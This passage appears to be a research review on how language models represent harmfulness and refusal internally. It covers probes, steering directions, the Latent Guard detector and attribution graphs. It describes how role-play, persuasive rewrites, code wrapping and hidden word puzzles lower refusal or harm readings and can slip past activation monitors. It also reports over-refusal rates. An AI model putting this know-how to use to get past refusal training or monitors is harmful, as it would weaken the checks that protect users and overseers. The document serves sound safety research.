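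The task counts every "No" as a refusal, but a model that replies "No" when asked about harm has answered the question. A model pushed towards refusal in the ordinary sense should decline to answer. The result is consistent with a direction that favours negative openings over agreeable ones, and Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as carrying mainly surface-level refusal signals. The result is therefore convincing evidence that the refusal direction is not a harm judgement, but weaker evidence that it represents a decision to refuse.

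Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template, because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. In a fairer comparison, they took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several positions and added each to the tokens before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed the most "No" replies to "Certainly" in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

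Attempts to repeat the task have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen2.5 14B and flipped 33% of its replies, and the same method flipped 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. When he repeated the Llama test with pushes of equal size and a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". He therefore makes the causal claim only for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues used the older Llama 3, so his result doesn't directly contradict theirs, but the effect may depend on the model and the size of the push more than their results suggest.

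### Harm without refusal training

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a model that nobody has trained to refuse might still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can test this on base models, which are trained only to predict text. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that linear probes could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in base models. In the chat versions, the MLPs pushed activations towards refusal more strongly and more selectively than in the base models.

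A probe on a base model may be picking up vocabulary rather than harmfulness. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controlled for this with a version of XSTest in which harmful and harmless prompts match on the surface. A probe given only surface cues had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Probes on five base models from the Mamba family, which process text without attention, reached 0.89 to 0.99. In Llama 3.1 8B, a conventional chat model, harmful and harmless prompts were perfectly separable.

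Reblitz-Richardson used published intermediate versions of OLMo-3 7B to compute the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests at the same template token before and after chat training. The resulting direction in the base model has a similarity of only 0.155 to the chat model's refusal direction. The directions that separate moral from neutral text changed less during chat training, keeping a similarity of about 0.76. Most of the refusal direction therefore seems to come from chat training, although the model could already recognise harm before then. Work with sparse autoencoders also supports a separation between the two signals, finding some features for harm and others for refusal.

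### Harm as one cause of refusal

A model that refuses harmful requests presumably uses some signal of harm to do so, even if that signal is distinct from its refusal signal. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a harm direction from one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B while they responded to 200 wrapped requests. This substantially lowered their refusal rates, which had been 94.5% and 93.0%. The same drop would be expected if the direction were partly a refusal direction, so the result needs support from a more targeted experiment.

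Reblitz-Richardson tested how the harm direction affects the refusal reading in OLMo-3. He paired requests that look alike but differ in harm, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. He then replaced part of one request's activation with the same part of the other's and measured how far the refusal reading moved. Swapping only the component along the harm direction reproduced about a third of the effect of a full swap, while swapping random components had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm component accounted for 59% of the full effect. These figures measure an internal reading, not the models' replies. OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for this test because it refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests in his test of intent.

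*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested how a harm signal affects a model that is going to refuse anyway. It used questions that treat Gemma 2 9B as a person, which the model already declines, and added to its activations a direction that separates harmful from normal prompts. The model still refused, but its explanation changed. Words about unsafe content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. So when a model is already going to refuse, its activations can carry information that changes the stated reason but not the decision. However, the experiment added that information artificially and doesn't show how much of it an ordinary refusal contains.

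### When a harmful request gets an answer

A model that answers a disguised harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still failed to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in codes, points out that developers need to repair the connection between the harm signal and refusal if the signal is intact, but need better safety data if the signal is weak. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two failures. The study tried to distinguish them with a probe, but withdrew that analysis because the probe hadn't passed a causal test.

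Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of failure. Role-play templates and meaningless strings of added text usually lowered the refusal reading, and in some of these cases the harm reading stayed high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes also pushed the harm reading below zero. One such rewrite presents a plan for hacking a government database as an educational exercise in defence. A monitor that relies on the harm reading could miss such a prompt, but a low reading is less clearly wrong about the text as written.

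Chua and colleagues compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27. A role-play persona lowered the refusal reading and left the harm reading high. Wrapping the request in program code lowered both. Rewriting the request in milder terms lowered the harm reading but raised the refusal reading, even though the model then answered. This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal reading at the end of the prompt measures the model's decision.

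They then trained models so that the two readings would rise together on harmful prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43% to 9%, compared with 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. The two methods differed more in over-refusal. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused fell from 10.9% to 3.5% with the coupled training but rose to 23.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Other parts of the training objective may have contributed to these results, so they are only indirect evidence that the attacks exploited a gap between judging a prompt harmful and refusing it.

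### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm reading into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the cluster score at the last instruction token over all layers and flags the prompt if the result is positive. The centres need only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the figure for Llama Guard 3:

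| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an added nonsense string | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, persuasively rewritten | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, in a role-play template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

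Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, ties one and loses three. Its worst loss is on role-play templates with Qwen2, where it misses nearly half of the harmful prompts. The test sets contain only prompts that the chat model handled wrongly, so a perfect refusal detector would misclassify them all. Even Latent Guard's lower scores therefore show that the harm reading adds information to the refusal reading.

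Latent Guard's advantage over Llama Guard largely disappears on prompts from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, the Llama 3 version of Latent Guard catches 31.7% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 16.5% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3 catches 47.2% and wrongly flags 7.4%. The Llama 2 version of Latent Guard catches 72.7% but wrongly flags almost two thirds of safe messages.

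On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version catches between 20% and 51% of unsafe text, depending on the category, while Llama Guard 3 catches between 50% and 94%. Adding a few examples from the relevant category, such as 50 for sexual content, raises the Qwen2 figures to between 83% and 95%. The improvement makes sense if different kinds of harm have different directions. Zhao and colleagues report results only for the unsafe text in this dataset, so we can't tell whether the extra examples also increased false alarms.

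Latent Guard kept working when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 examples to answer harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not seen before, but the harm reading at the last instruction token barely changed. This is perhaps their clearest evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, because the prompts stay the same and only the model's behaviour changes. The attack was narrow, and the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that larger models may encode harm and refusal differently.

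In the fine-tuned models, activations at the last prompt token also kept some trace of the old distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, which suggests that they hold more than what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues compared harmless prompts with harmful prompts that the fine-tuned model now answered. The model answers both groups, so a record of its behaviour alone would not separate them. But the difference between their mean activations at the last prompt token still worked as a refusal direction. Adding it to harmless prompts made the model refuse, though somewhat less reliably after more fine-tuning.

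For a monitor that watches refusals, the corresponding comparison is between harmful and harmless prompts, both of which the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding from *COSMIC* that the direction given by the difference between these groups' activations at the last prompt token may not be effective at causing refusals. This would be expected if subtracting one refused group from the other cancels the refusal signal. The remainder could be a judgement of harm or a difference in topic and style between the two datasets. The reply inversion task could help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhao and colleagues did not run it with this direction.

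## Whether the content of a request remains in the state that leads to a refusal

An operator who wants to track refused requests needs to know what the user asked for as well as that the model refused. "Content" can mean three things here. If a user asks how to steal a car without getting caught and the model refuses, the topic is cars and theft, the category of harm is crime, and the withheld answer is the method the model would otherwise have described. A question about insuring a car against theft has much the same topic but no category of harm, while a question about forging a cheque has the same category but a different topic. Two questions about stealing cars can share both and still have different answers. An activation could hold the category without the topic, or both without the answer, so each needs its own evidence.

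### An argument that the content is gone

There is a natural argument that none of this content is left at the last prompt token when a model is about to refuse:

1. The activation at the last prompt token serves to predict the next token.
2. Refusals open in the same way whatever the user asked.
3. An activation holds only the information that the model uses.
4. So before a refusal, the activation holds the refusal and not the content of the request.

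Strictly, only the last layer's output at the last prompt token serves just to predict the next token. Later positions can attend to the lower layers, so training also rewards the model for storing information there that helps predict later tokens. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single activation encoded plans for tokens further ahead.

Refusals mostly open alike. Howard and colleagues compared 8,512 greedy refusals with their lists of known refusal openings, and all but 715 matched. But some of the exceptions depend on the topic. For example, a reply to a message about suicide may open with sympathy or the number of a crisis line, so even its first few tokens reflect what the user wrote.

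Refusals with a standard opening often name the topic too. Llama 3 refused the harmless question about strangling options with "I can't provide information on how to strangle options". It also repeated the user's words when it declined to give the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. The model therefore has to use the topic within about ten tokens of the last prompt token.

This doesn't show that the topic is stored at the last prompt token, because the model can take the word "strangle" from the user's question. Blocking attention from the answer to the user's text would test this, since the answer could then draw only on the template tokens. If the refusals still named the topic, the template tokens must have carried it. If they stopped naming it, those tokens could still contain the topic in a form that the model doesn't normally read from them.

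The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that an activation holds only what the model uses. Information persists in the residual stream by default, and training puts little pressure on the model to delete what does no harm. The model also has to process a request before it can refuse it, so its early layers presumably gather much the same information about requests it will refuse as about those it will answer.

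*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a mathematical argument against this step. It proves that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that this remains true after training. In principle, then, the activation identifies the whole prompt. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the difference is large enough for a probe to use. Two activations that differed only in the eighth decimal place would still count as different, but a probe trained on a few hundred examples could not tell them apart.

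So the argument doesn't prove its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true in the sense relevant to monitoring, which is whether a simple probe can read the content. The near-perfect decoding of a prompt's domain in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't settle this, because the activations came from unsafe replies the model had already begun.

### Comparing directions between categories of harm

Zhao and colleagues compared categories of harm using CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted into categories such as fraud and physical harm. For each category, they computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those of the other categories, while the average for its refusal direction was 0.89. Zhao and colleagues take this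 as a further sign that the last prompt token does not encode features specific to one kind of harm.

A similarity of 0.89 leaves more room for such features than it seems to. Suppose the direction for each category is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of its own of length t, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The similarity between two categories is then

cosine similarity = 1 / (1 + t²)

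The similarity of 0.6 at the last instruction token gives t ≈ 0.82, and the similarity of 0.89 at the last prompt token gives t ≈ 0.35. So at the last prompt token, each category could still have its own component about a third as long as the shared one. A probe could use that component if prompts from the same category are similar along it, but the averages don't show whether they are. The comparison is good evidence that the category makes up a smaller share of the difference at the last prompt token than at the last instruction token, but not that the category is missing.

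The high similarity between refusal directions fits what Joad and colleagues found for crime and hate speech in Gemma 2 9B. But the typical similarity between their eleven directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals formed a separate group from those for incomplete or unsupported requests. The refusal direction seems to depend more on the reason for refusing than on the kind of harm.

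Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the differences between harmfulness directions matter causally. They took requests about hate, harassment and violence and asked Qwen2 whether each could cause harm, as in their reply inversion task. Then they subtracted the harmfulness direction of one category at a time and counted how often the model replied "No", using the best layer for each direction:

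| Direction subtracted | "No" replies |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The direction for adult content worked as well as the category's own, so the model doesn't keep all the categories apart. The figure for political campaigning may also be low more because the requests are mild than because of their subject. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used only the seven CatQA categories that its models refused more than 80% of the time, which did not include political campaigning. A direction computed from requests that a model barely represents as harmful would probably be a weak harmfulness direction for any category. In any case, this experiment used directions from the last instruction token, so it isn't evidence of what the refusing state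 contains.

### Fifty-five probes and one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used much finer categories of harm in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate linear probe on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, such as employment scams, weapons and data theft. The probes were 90% accurate on average, which might suggest that the model represents the 55 kinds of harm separately.

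Each probe learned to tell ten prompts in its subcategory from ten everyday instructions, so a probe for weapons could succeed by detecting harm in general rather than weapons in particular. The weights suggest that the probes mostly did this. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions.

Shah and colleagues also listed, for each of several probes, the ten words from a set of toxic and ordinary text that triggered it most strongly. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise". A monitor probably couldn't use such probes to tell the two subjects apart.

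None of this shows that the model lacks finer categories, because nobody trained a probe to distinguish weapons from data theft. The probes also read every token of the prompt rather than only the last one. A probe meant to identify the kind of harm needs to be trained to distinguish one kind of harmful prompt from other kinds.

### Ten categories at the last prompt token

Howard and colleagues did train such a probe, in an appendix to their work on refusal under random sampling. They ran Qwen2.5 7B on harmful prompts from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset whose labels include violence, privacy, controlled substances and seven other categories. They trained a linear probe on 10,583 of these prompts to score all ten categories from the activation at the last prompt token. They used another 592 prompts to choose the layer and 982 to test the result.

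AUROC averaged 0.937 over the ten categories, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. A readout trained on shuffled labels scored 0.497. Because all the prompts were harmful, detecting harm in general could not have produced these scores. This is the most direct evidence that the category of harm is readable at the last prompt token.

Howard and colleagues didn't limit the test to prompts that the model refused, and they don't report how many it refused. The AUROC of 0.937 is too high for the readout to have worked only on the answered prompts, unless refusals were fairly rare. If refused prompts held no trace of their category, the readout would do no better than chance when comparing two of them. Suppose the model refused half of the prompts in every category. A quarter of all comparisons would then be between two refused prompts, and the readout would get half of these wrong,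 so its AUROC could not exceed 0.875 even if it got every other comparison right. By the same calculation, an AUROC of 0.937 would be possible only if the model refused no more than about 35% of the prompts.

That seems low for Qwen2.5, which refused 91 of the 100 harmful prompts in JBB, although the Aegis prompts may be milder. The calculation, which also assumes that refusals are about equally common in each category, makes it likely that some refusing states hold the category. Testing the same readout on refused prompts alone would give much better evidence.

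The readout may also depend mostly on vocabulary, like the first-layer probes of Collu and colleagues. The readout's AUROC was already 0.903 after the first layer, and the other 27 layers added only about 0.03. According to work cited by Zhao and colleagues, sparse features for harm also often respond to dangerous words in the prompt. A trace of the vocabulary might be enough to record plainly worded requests, but it would be much less useful if a user asked about the same drug under a code name.

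### Reasons and tasks in refused prompts

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared prompts that models refuse because they lack the knowledge with prompts that they refuse because an answer would be unsafe. A request for a phone number can be of either kind, since the person may be fictional or may be real and entitled to privacy. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. In each set, two prompts call for a refusal, one of each kind, and the other two are versions that the model should answer. They kept only sets that all six models handled as intended.

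Son and colleagues subtracted the activations at the last prompt token for answerable versions of requests from those for the refused versions. This gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The part specific to each kind of refusal became clear mainly in the last layers, where the logit lens linked the difference to words like "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals and "presently" for knowledge refusals. They describe the model as first committing to refusal and then specifying the reason.

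The refusing state therefore isn't the same for every refusal, but a difference that appears so late may largely reflect the wording of the coming reply. There are some signs of an earlier one. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, and this gap was present from the early layers. Since all four prompts in a set share a topic, the experiment can't show whether the topic remains in that state.

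Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied another part of a request, the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, and looked at harmless requests that the model refused because the text in them sounded dangerous, such as a request to translate a question about making a toxic gas. The activations of these refused prompts stayed near those of answered prompts with the same task and did not gather in a separate region for refusals.

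Maskey and colleagues measured how clearly the activations separate by task and by refusal, using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. The score for the five tasks peaked at 0.45, compared with 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task. So the task remained in the activation when the model refused, and the activations separated more clearly by task than by refusal. But the prompts for each task share a fixed instruction, such as "Translate the following sentence". A probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6, which Maskey and colleagues attribute to these templates. Topics rarely come with a fixed phrase, so they may be harder to identify from the activation.

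### Answers the model withholds

The withheld answer is the most sensitive kind of content, because if it could be read from a refusing state, someone with access to the activations could obtain information that the model had declined to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, came close to testing whether this is possible. They chose questions that models often refuse and that have numerical answers, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. These quantities often have no reliable true value, and the study examined only what number the model would give.

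They obtained the numbers with wrapped requests, for instance by placing five example questions and answers before the real question. They gave the model the sentence "This document describes [entity]", with the name of a country or occupation filled in, and stored the activation at the sentence's last token. They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's number from that activation.

In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half of the variation in the model's answers. The correlations were clearly lower in Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, although many were still around 0.6. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the correlation at the best layer for each question, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

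None of these activations comes from a refusing state. The sentence about a document contains no request, so the model has nothing to refuse and no answer to withhold. The experiment shows that when the model reads a country's name, its activations contain information from which a probe can estimate the number. The probe may have learned to do this indirectly, for example by giving rich countries higher values.

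Shrivastava and Holtzman have some evidence that the model draws on the same information. They asked it which of two entities had more of some attribute, for up to 15,000 pairs, and turned the choices into a ranking. For the IQ and the share of women in different occupations, the rankings correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7. But they needed wrapped requests for this too, so the model was answering rather than refusing.

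Their method could be adapted to activations that precede a refusal. A researcher would ask the questions plainly, keep only the refused ones, read the activation at the last prompt token, and check whether the probe detects the answer or only the country. If a probe for IQ predicts the model's IQ figure for a country equally well from a refused question about IQ and from a refused question about crime there, it is detecting only the country. If it predicts the figure better from the question about IQ, the model has probably begun to compute the answer that it will withhold.

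Even a positive result would cover only short answers. A model can compute a number before it writes anything, but each step in a long set of instructions probably depends on the text written so far, so the model may not have computed most of them by the last prompt token.

### A test on refused prompts only

A test of whether the topic remains in the state that leads to a refusal should use only refused prompts. Suppose a researcher collects 500 prompts that a model refuses, with 100 each on weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and self-harm. The researcher trains a probe to predict the topic from the activation at the last prompt token, using 400 prompts to train and 100 to test, and repeats this five times so that every prompt is tested once. The researcher then trains and tests a second probe in the same way at the last instruction token. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time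 and would rarely score outside a range of about 16% to 24%.

The test needs several controls:

- **Words.** A classifier that sees only the text will name the topic easily, because the prompts mention it. The test prompts should therefore avoid the telltale words of the training prompts. If the fraud prompts used for training mention cheques and credit cards, those used for testing might mention invoices and charities. The text classifier should then do badly, and a probe that still does well must be reading something more general than vocabulary.
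- **Endings.** All prompts should end in the same token, so that the probe at the last instruction token can't rely on punctuation.
- **Replies.** All refusals should open with the same words. Otherwise the probe could recognise self-harm from the sympathetic opening that the model is about to write.
- **Answered prompts.** The researcher should also train the probe on harmless questions about the same five topics that the model answers, to check that it can find a topic at this position at all.

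If the probe scored 22% at the last prompt token, 90% at the last instruction token and 85% on the answered prompts, the argument that refusing states lack content would be right in practice, at least for linear probes. If the score on answered prompts were also close to 20%, the low scores would be due to the reading position or the probe rather than refusal.

A middling score, such as 40%, is ambiguous. The activation might contain a little information about every topic, or it might only separate self-harm from the rest. A probe that classified all 100 self-harm prompts correctly and chose at random among the other four topics would get about 100 of the remaining 400 right, which also gives 40%. A table of which topics the probe confuses would distinguish these cases. The difference matters to an operator, who in the second case might be able to count refused requests about self-harm but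 not those about hacking.

An accuracy of 90% at predicting the topic from the activation would show that the topic is easy to read there and that the refusal hasn't displaced it. If accuracy fell to 30% on prompts with unfamiliar words, the activation would mainly hold a trace of the vocabulary. Even 90% on those prompts would not show that the model uses the topic at this position. To test that, a researcher could swap the part of the activation that encodes the topic between two refused prompts and check whether the model then declines to help with the other prompt's topic.

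No published study seems to have run this test in full, though one may exist. The ten-category readout by Howard and colleagues comes closest, but it isn't restricted to refused prompts, includes no comparison with the last instruction token, and doesn't control for words. Judging by that readout's AUROC, a probe would probably score well above 20% on plainly worded refused prompts. Its score without the familiar words is much harder to predict, because so much of the signal was already present after one layer.

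## What sparse features and word readouts show before a refusal

A probe trained on weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and self-harm cannot show that a refused request was about poaching. With sparse features or a word readout, a researcher can look up which features are active or which words rank highest at the last prompt token, and perhaps find a subject that nobody thought to look for. Finding the subject of refused requests this way would be evidence against the argument that a refusing state lacks content. Never finding it would give the argument only limited support, because both tools can miss content that is present.

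### How unlabelled readings mislead

Training an SAE produces directions without names, so a language model usually writes a short description of each feature based on the text snippets that activate it most. That description may not match what the feature does. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, lists several features that help cause refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, including one described as relating to advertising and promotional content. An operator who trusted that description could easily mistake a refused request for one about marketing. Yeo and colleagues therefore selected features by their effect on the model and looked at the descriptions afterwards.

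An SAE also can't reveal anything missing from its dictionary, the set of features it learned in training. Many published SAEs were trained on base models' activations on ordinary text, which contains few refusals. When Yeo and colleagues used such an SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original. Training the SAE further on chats raised the similarity to 0.98. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. With such a dictionary, the activations before a refusal might seem to represent mostly the prompt's topic because the SAE has few features for refusal.

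The Jacobian lens has a different limitation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept. They split each concept's vector into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

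Whether a word appears in the readout also depends on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it chose suitable words, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. So if "fraud" is missing from the readout before a refusal, the model may still represent fraud in a form that the lens doesn't pick up. The word may be of little use for writing a standard refusal.

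### Tracing a refusal back through the layers

The refusal direction gives researchers a place to start looking for content. If they know which direction leads to a refusal, they can search earlier layers for the features that push the activation that way. Earlier work cited by Yeo and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B:

1. Run a prompt through the model and measure how far the activation at the last prompt token points along the refusal direction at layer 15. Call this number R.
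2. Compute the gradient of R with respect to the layer 5 activation at every token of the prompt. The gradient is the direction in which a small change would raise R fastest.
3. For each sparse feature, multiply its direction d by the gradient at each token and add up the results:

   score = Σ d · ∂R/∂h

Here h is the layer 5 activation at a token, and the sum runs over all tokens of the prompt. A high score predicts that strengthening the feature would push the model towards refusal. The test is to add a high-scoring feature to the activations at the prompt tokens, but not the answer tokens, and see whether the model refuses.

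The last step is necessary because a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, and the actual push is large.

The researchers tried this on three harmless prompts that the model normally answers. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, and the top features included one for sexual content. The features with the most negative scores concerned friendly gestures and farewells, as one would expect if the method finds different ways to interpret the request. Another prompt asked how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory. Adding a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse, and the reason it gave was the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen.

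I would treat these as illustrations, because the researchers wrote the three prompts to lie close to the border between answering and refusing and expected less interpretable features for prompts further from it. It is also unclear how the topic reached the text of the refusal. The researchers strengthened the feature at every prompt token, so the model could have taken the topic directly from the user's words instead of from the last prompt token.

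### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo and colleagues extended the search to requests that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B normally refuse. In each layer, they kept the ten sparse features most similar to the refusal direction. From these, they kept the 20 that they estimated contributed most to a reply opening with "I", as these models' refusals often do. Both steps were needed. Without the similarity filter, the top features in Gemma were often about things like creativity or programming syntax.

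To separate harm from refusal, the researchers repeated the search on each of seven categories of harmful request from CatQA. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama came up in every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They treated the features that came up in only some categories as harm features. Reversing the refusal features made the models produce harmful answers much more often than reversing the harm features did. In Llama, reversing the harm features alone had little effect.

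The category features still matter, because they drive the shared ones. Yeo and colleagues reversed the harm features by multiplying their activations by −3 and measured the refusal features on the closing template tokens, where these are strongest. As a control, they did the same to a random set of features 100 times as large:

| Effect | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in refusal features after reversing harm features | 48% | 51% |
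| Drop in refusal features after reversing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I" after reversing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I" after reversing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that harm features help to cause refusal features. The harm features often act on the dangerous words in the prompt. One feature for risky behaviour had its strongest effect on "overdosing". But Yeo and colleagues left out the template tokens when they located these features, because activations there tend to be large and they wanted to find where each feature first became active. Their examples don't rule out harm features at the end of the prompt.

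A different comparison suggests that, at least in Gemma, harm features are active alongside refusal features at the final template tokens before some refusals. Yeo and colleagues took wrapped requests that the models had answered, had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm obvious, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the rewritten version. In Gemma, the harm features were 49% weaker in the wrapped version than in the refused one, and the difference came mainly from the final template tokens. In Llama, the harm features were only 10% weaker.

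This is some of the best evidence so far that a refusing state represents more than the refusal itself, but it depends on how Yeo and colleagues sorted the features. They had already limited the search to features similar to the refusal direction. On CatQA, the average similarity was 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features, a small difference, so some of the "harm" features could help produce a particular kind of refusal. A stricter test would select features for the subject of the request, regardless of their similarity to the refusal direction.

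### A classifier for unfamiliar wrapped requests

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether a probe on the refusal features alone copes better with unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the whole activation. They trained both on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. They then tested them on new plain harmful requests and on wrapped harmful requests that the model had answered. The accuracies seem to favour the refusal features strongly:

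| Model and probe | Plain harmful requests | Wrapped requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, whole activation | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B, refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole activation | 97% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The last column shows the share of wrapped attacks that each probe labelled harmless, not the share it caught. Yeo and colleagues counted that label as correct because the model had not refused these requests, and they wanted to know whether the probe had isolated the refusal signal. The refusal features did well because they were mostly weak when the model was about to answer.

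The 3% in Llama means that the probe on the whole activation flagged 97% of the harmful requests that the model was about to answer. This could help an operator who wants to catch such requests, but the test contained no harmless ones, so we can't tell whether the probe recognised harm or flagged almost everything. A random baseline for Llama had nearly the same scores, 99% and 1%, by calling nearly every prompt harmful.

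### Refusal circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The evidence described so far comes from small open models, but Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that used 30 million sparse features in place of the MLPs and kept the original attention patterns. This let them draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which shows the features that contributed to a chosen output token. They checked a graph by suppressing some of its features in the original model and observing what changed. For refusals, they usually chose "I" as the output token, because the model tends to open with "I apologize".

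One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write one for either product alone but refuses the combination, because mixing them releases a toxic gas. Neither word is a reliable sign of harm, so the refusal depends on what the model infers from the two together. Vocabulary alone could explain much of what many probes detect, but it wouldn't explain this refusal.

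For a plain request to make a weapon, the graph leads from features for the weapon to features for making one and for dangerous requests in general, then to features for refusal, and finally to the word "I". Lindsey and colleagues also drew graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently influenced the refusals, and they fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal.

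Features for specific dangers were mostly active in ordinary text, while features for harmful requests in general were mostly active in chats. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that chat training later connects them to a general signal that triggers refusal. This fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that specific harms are upstream of the refusal. It doesn't show whether the specific harm is still readable at the last prompt token, because the weapon features could act at the user's own words and pass only a general signal of harmfulness to the end of the prompt.

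In another case, the topic could not be read from the activations before the response began. Lindsey and colleagues studied a request that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle, asked how to make one, and told the model to answer at once. The model's answer began with the name of the weapon, but the attribution graph suggests that the model hadn't understood the request before it started to write. Separate groups of features each promoted one part of the word, and nothing in the graph combined them into the idea of a weapon. The model also had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which fits this explanation.

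On the template tokens, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were only about 2% as active as on the plain request. A less specific feature, often linked to refusal, was 30% as active. A monitor at the last prompt token would therefore have had little signal to use. The model began a harmful answer and refused only after its first sentence.

Writing the weapon's name wasn't enough to make the model refuse either. Lindsey and colleagues think the model had not yet connected the weapon with the request for instructions. When they strengthened a feature for that combination right after the name, the model could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for the weapon in general raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

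This failure differs from a refusal that displaces the topic because the model had never computed the topic, so a better reading tool couldn't recover it. But the graphs are an incomplete record of what the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their method also doesn't explain why a feature stays inactive or how attention selects the information it moves. A missing connection in a graph is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears and passes an intervention test.

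### Warning words in the middle of a message

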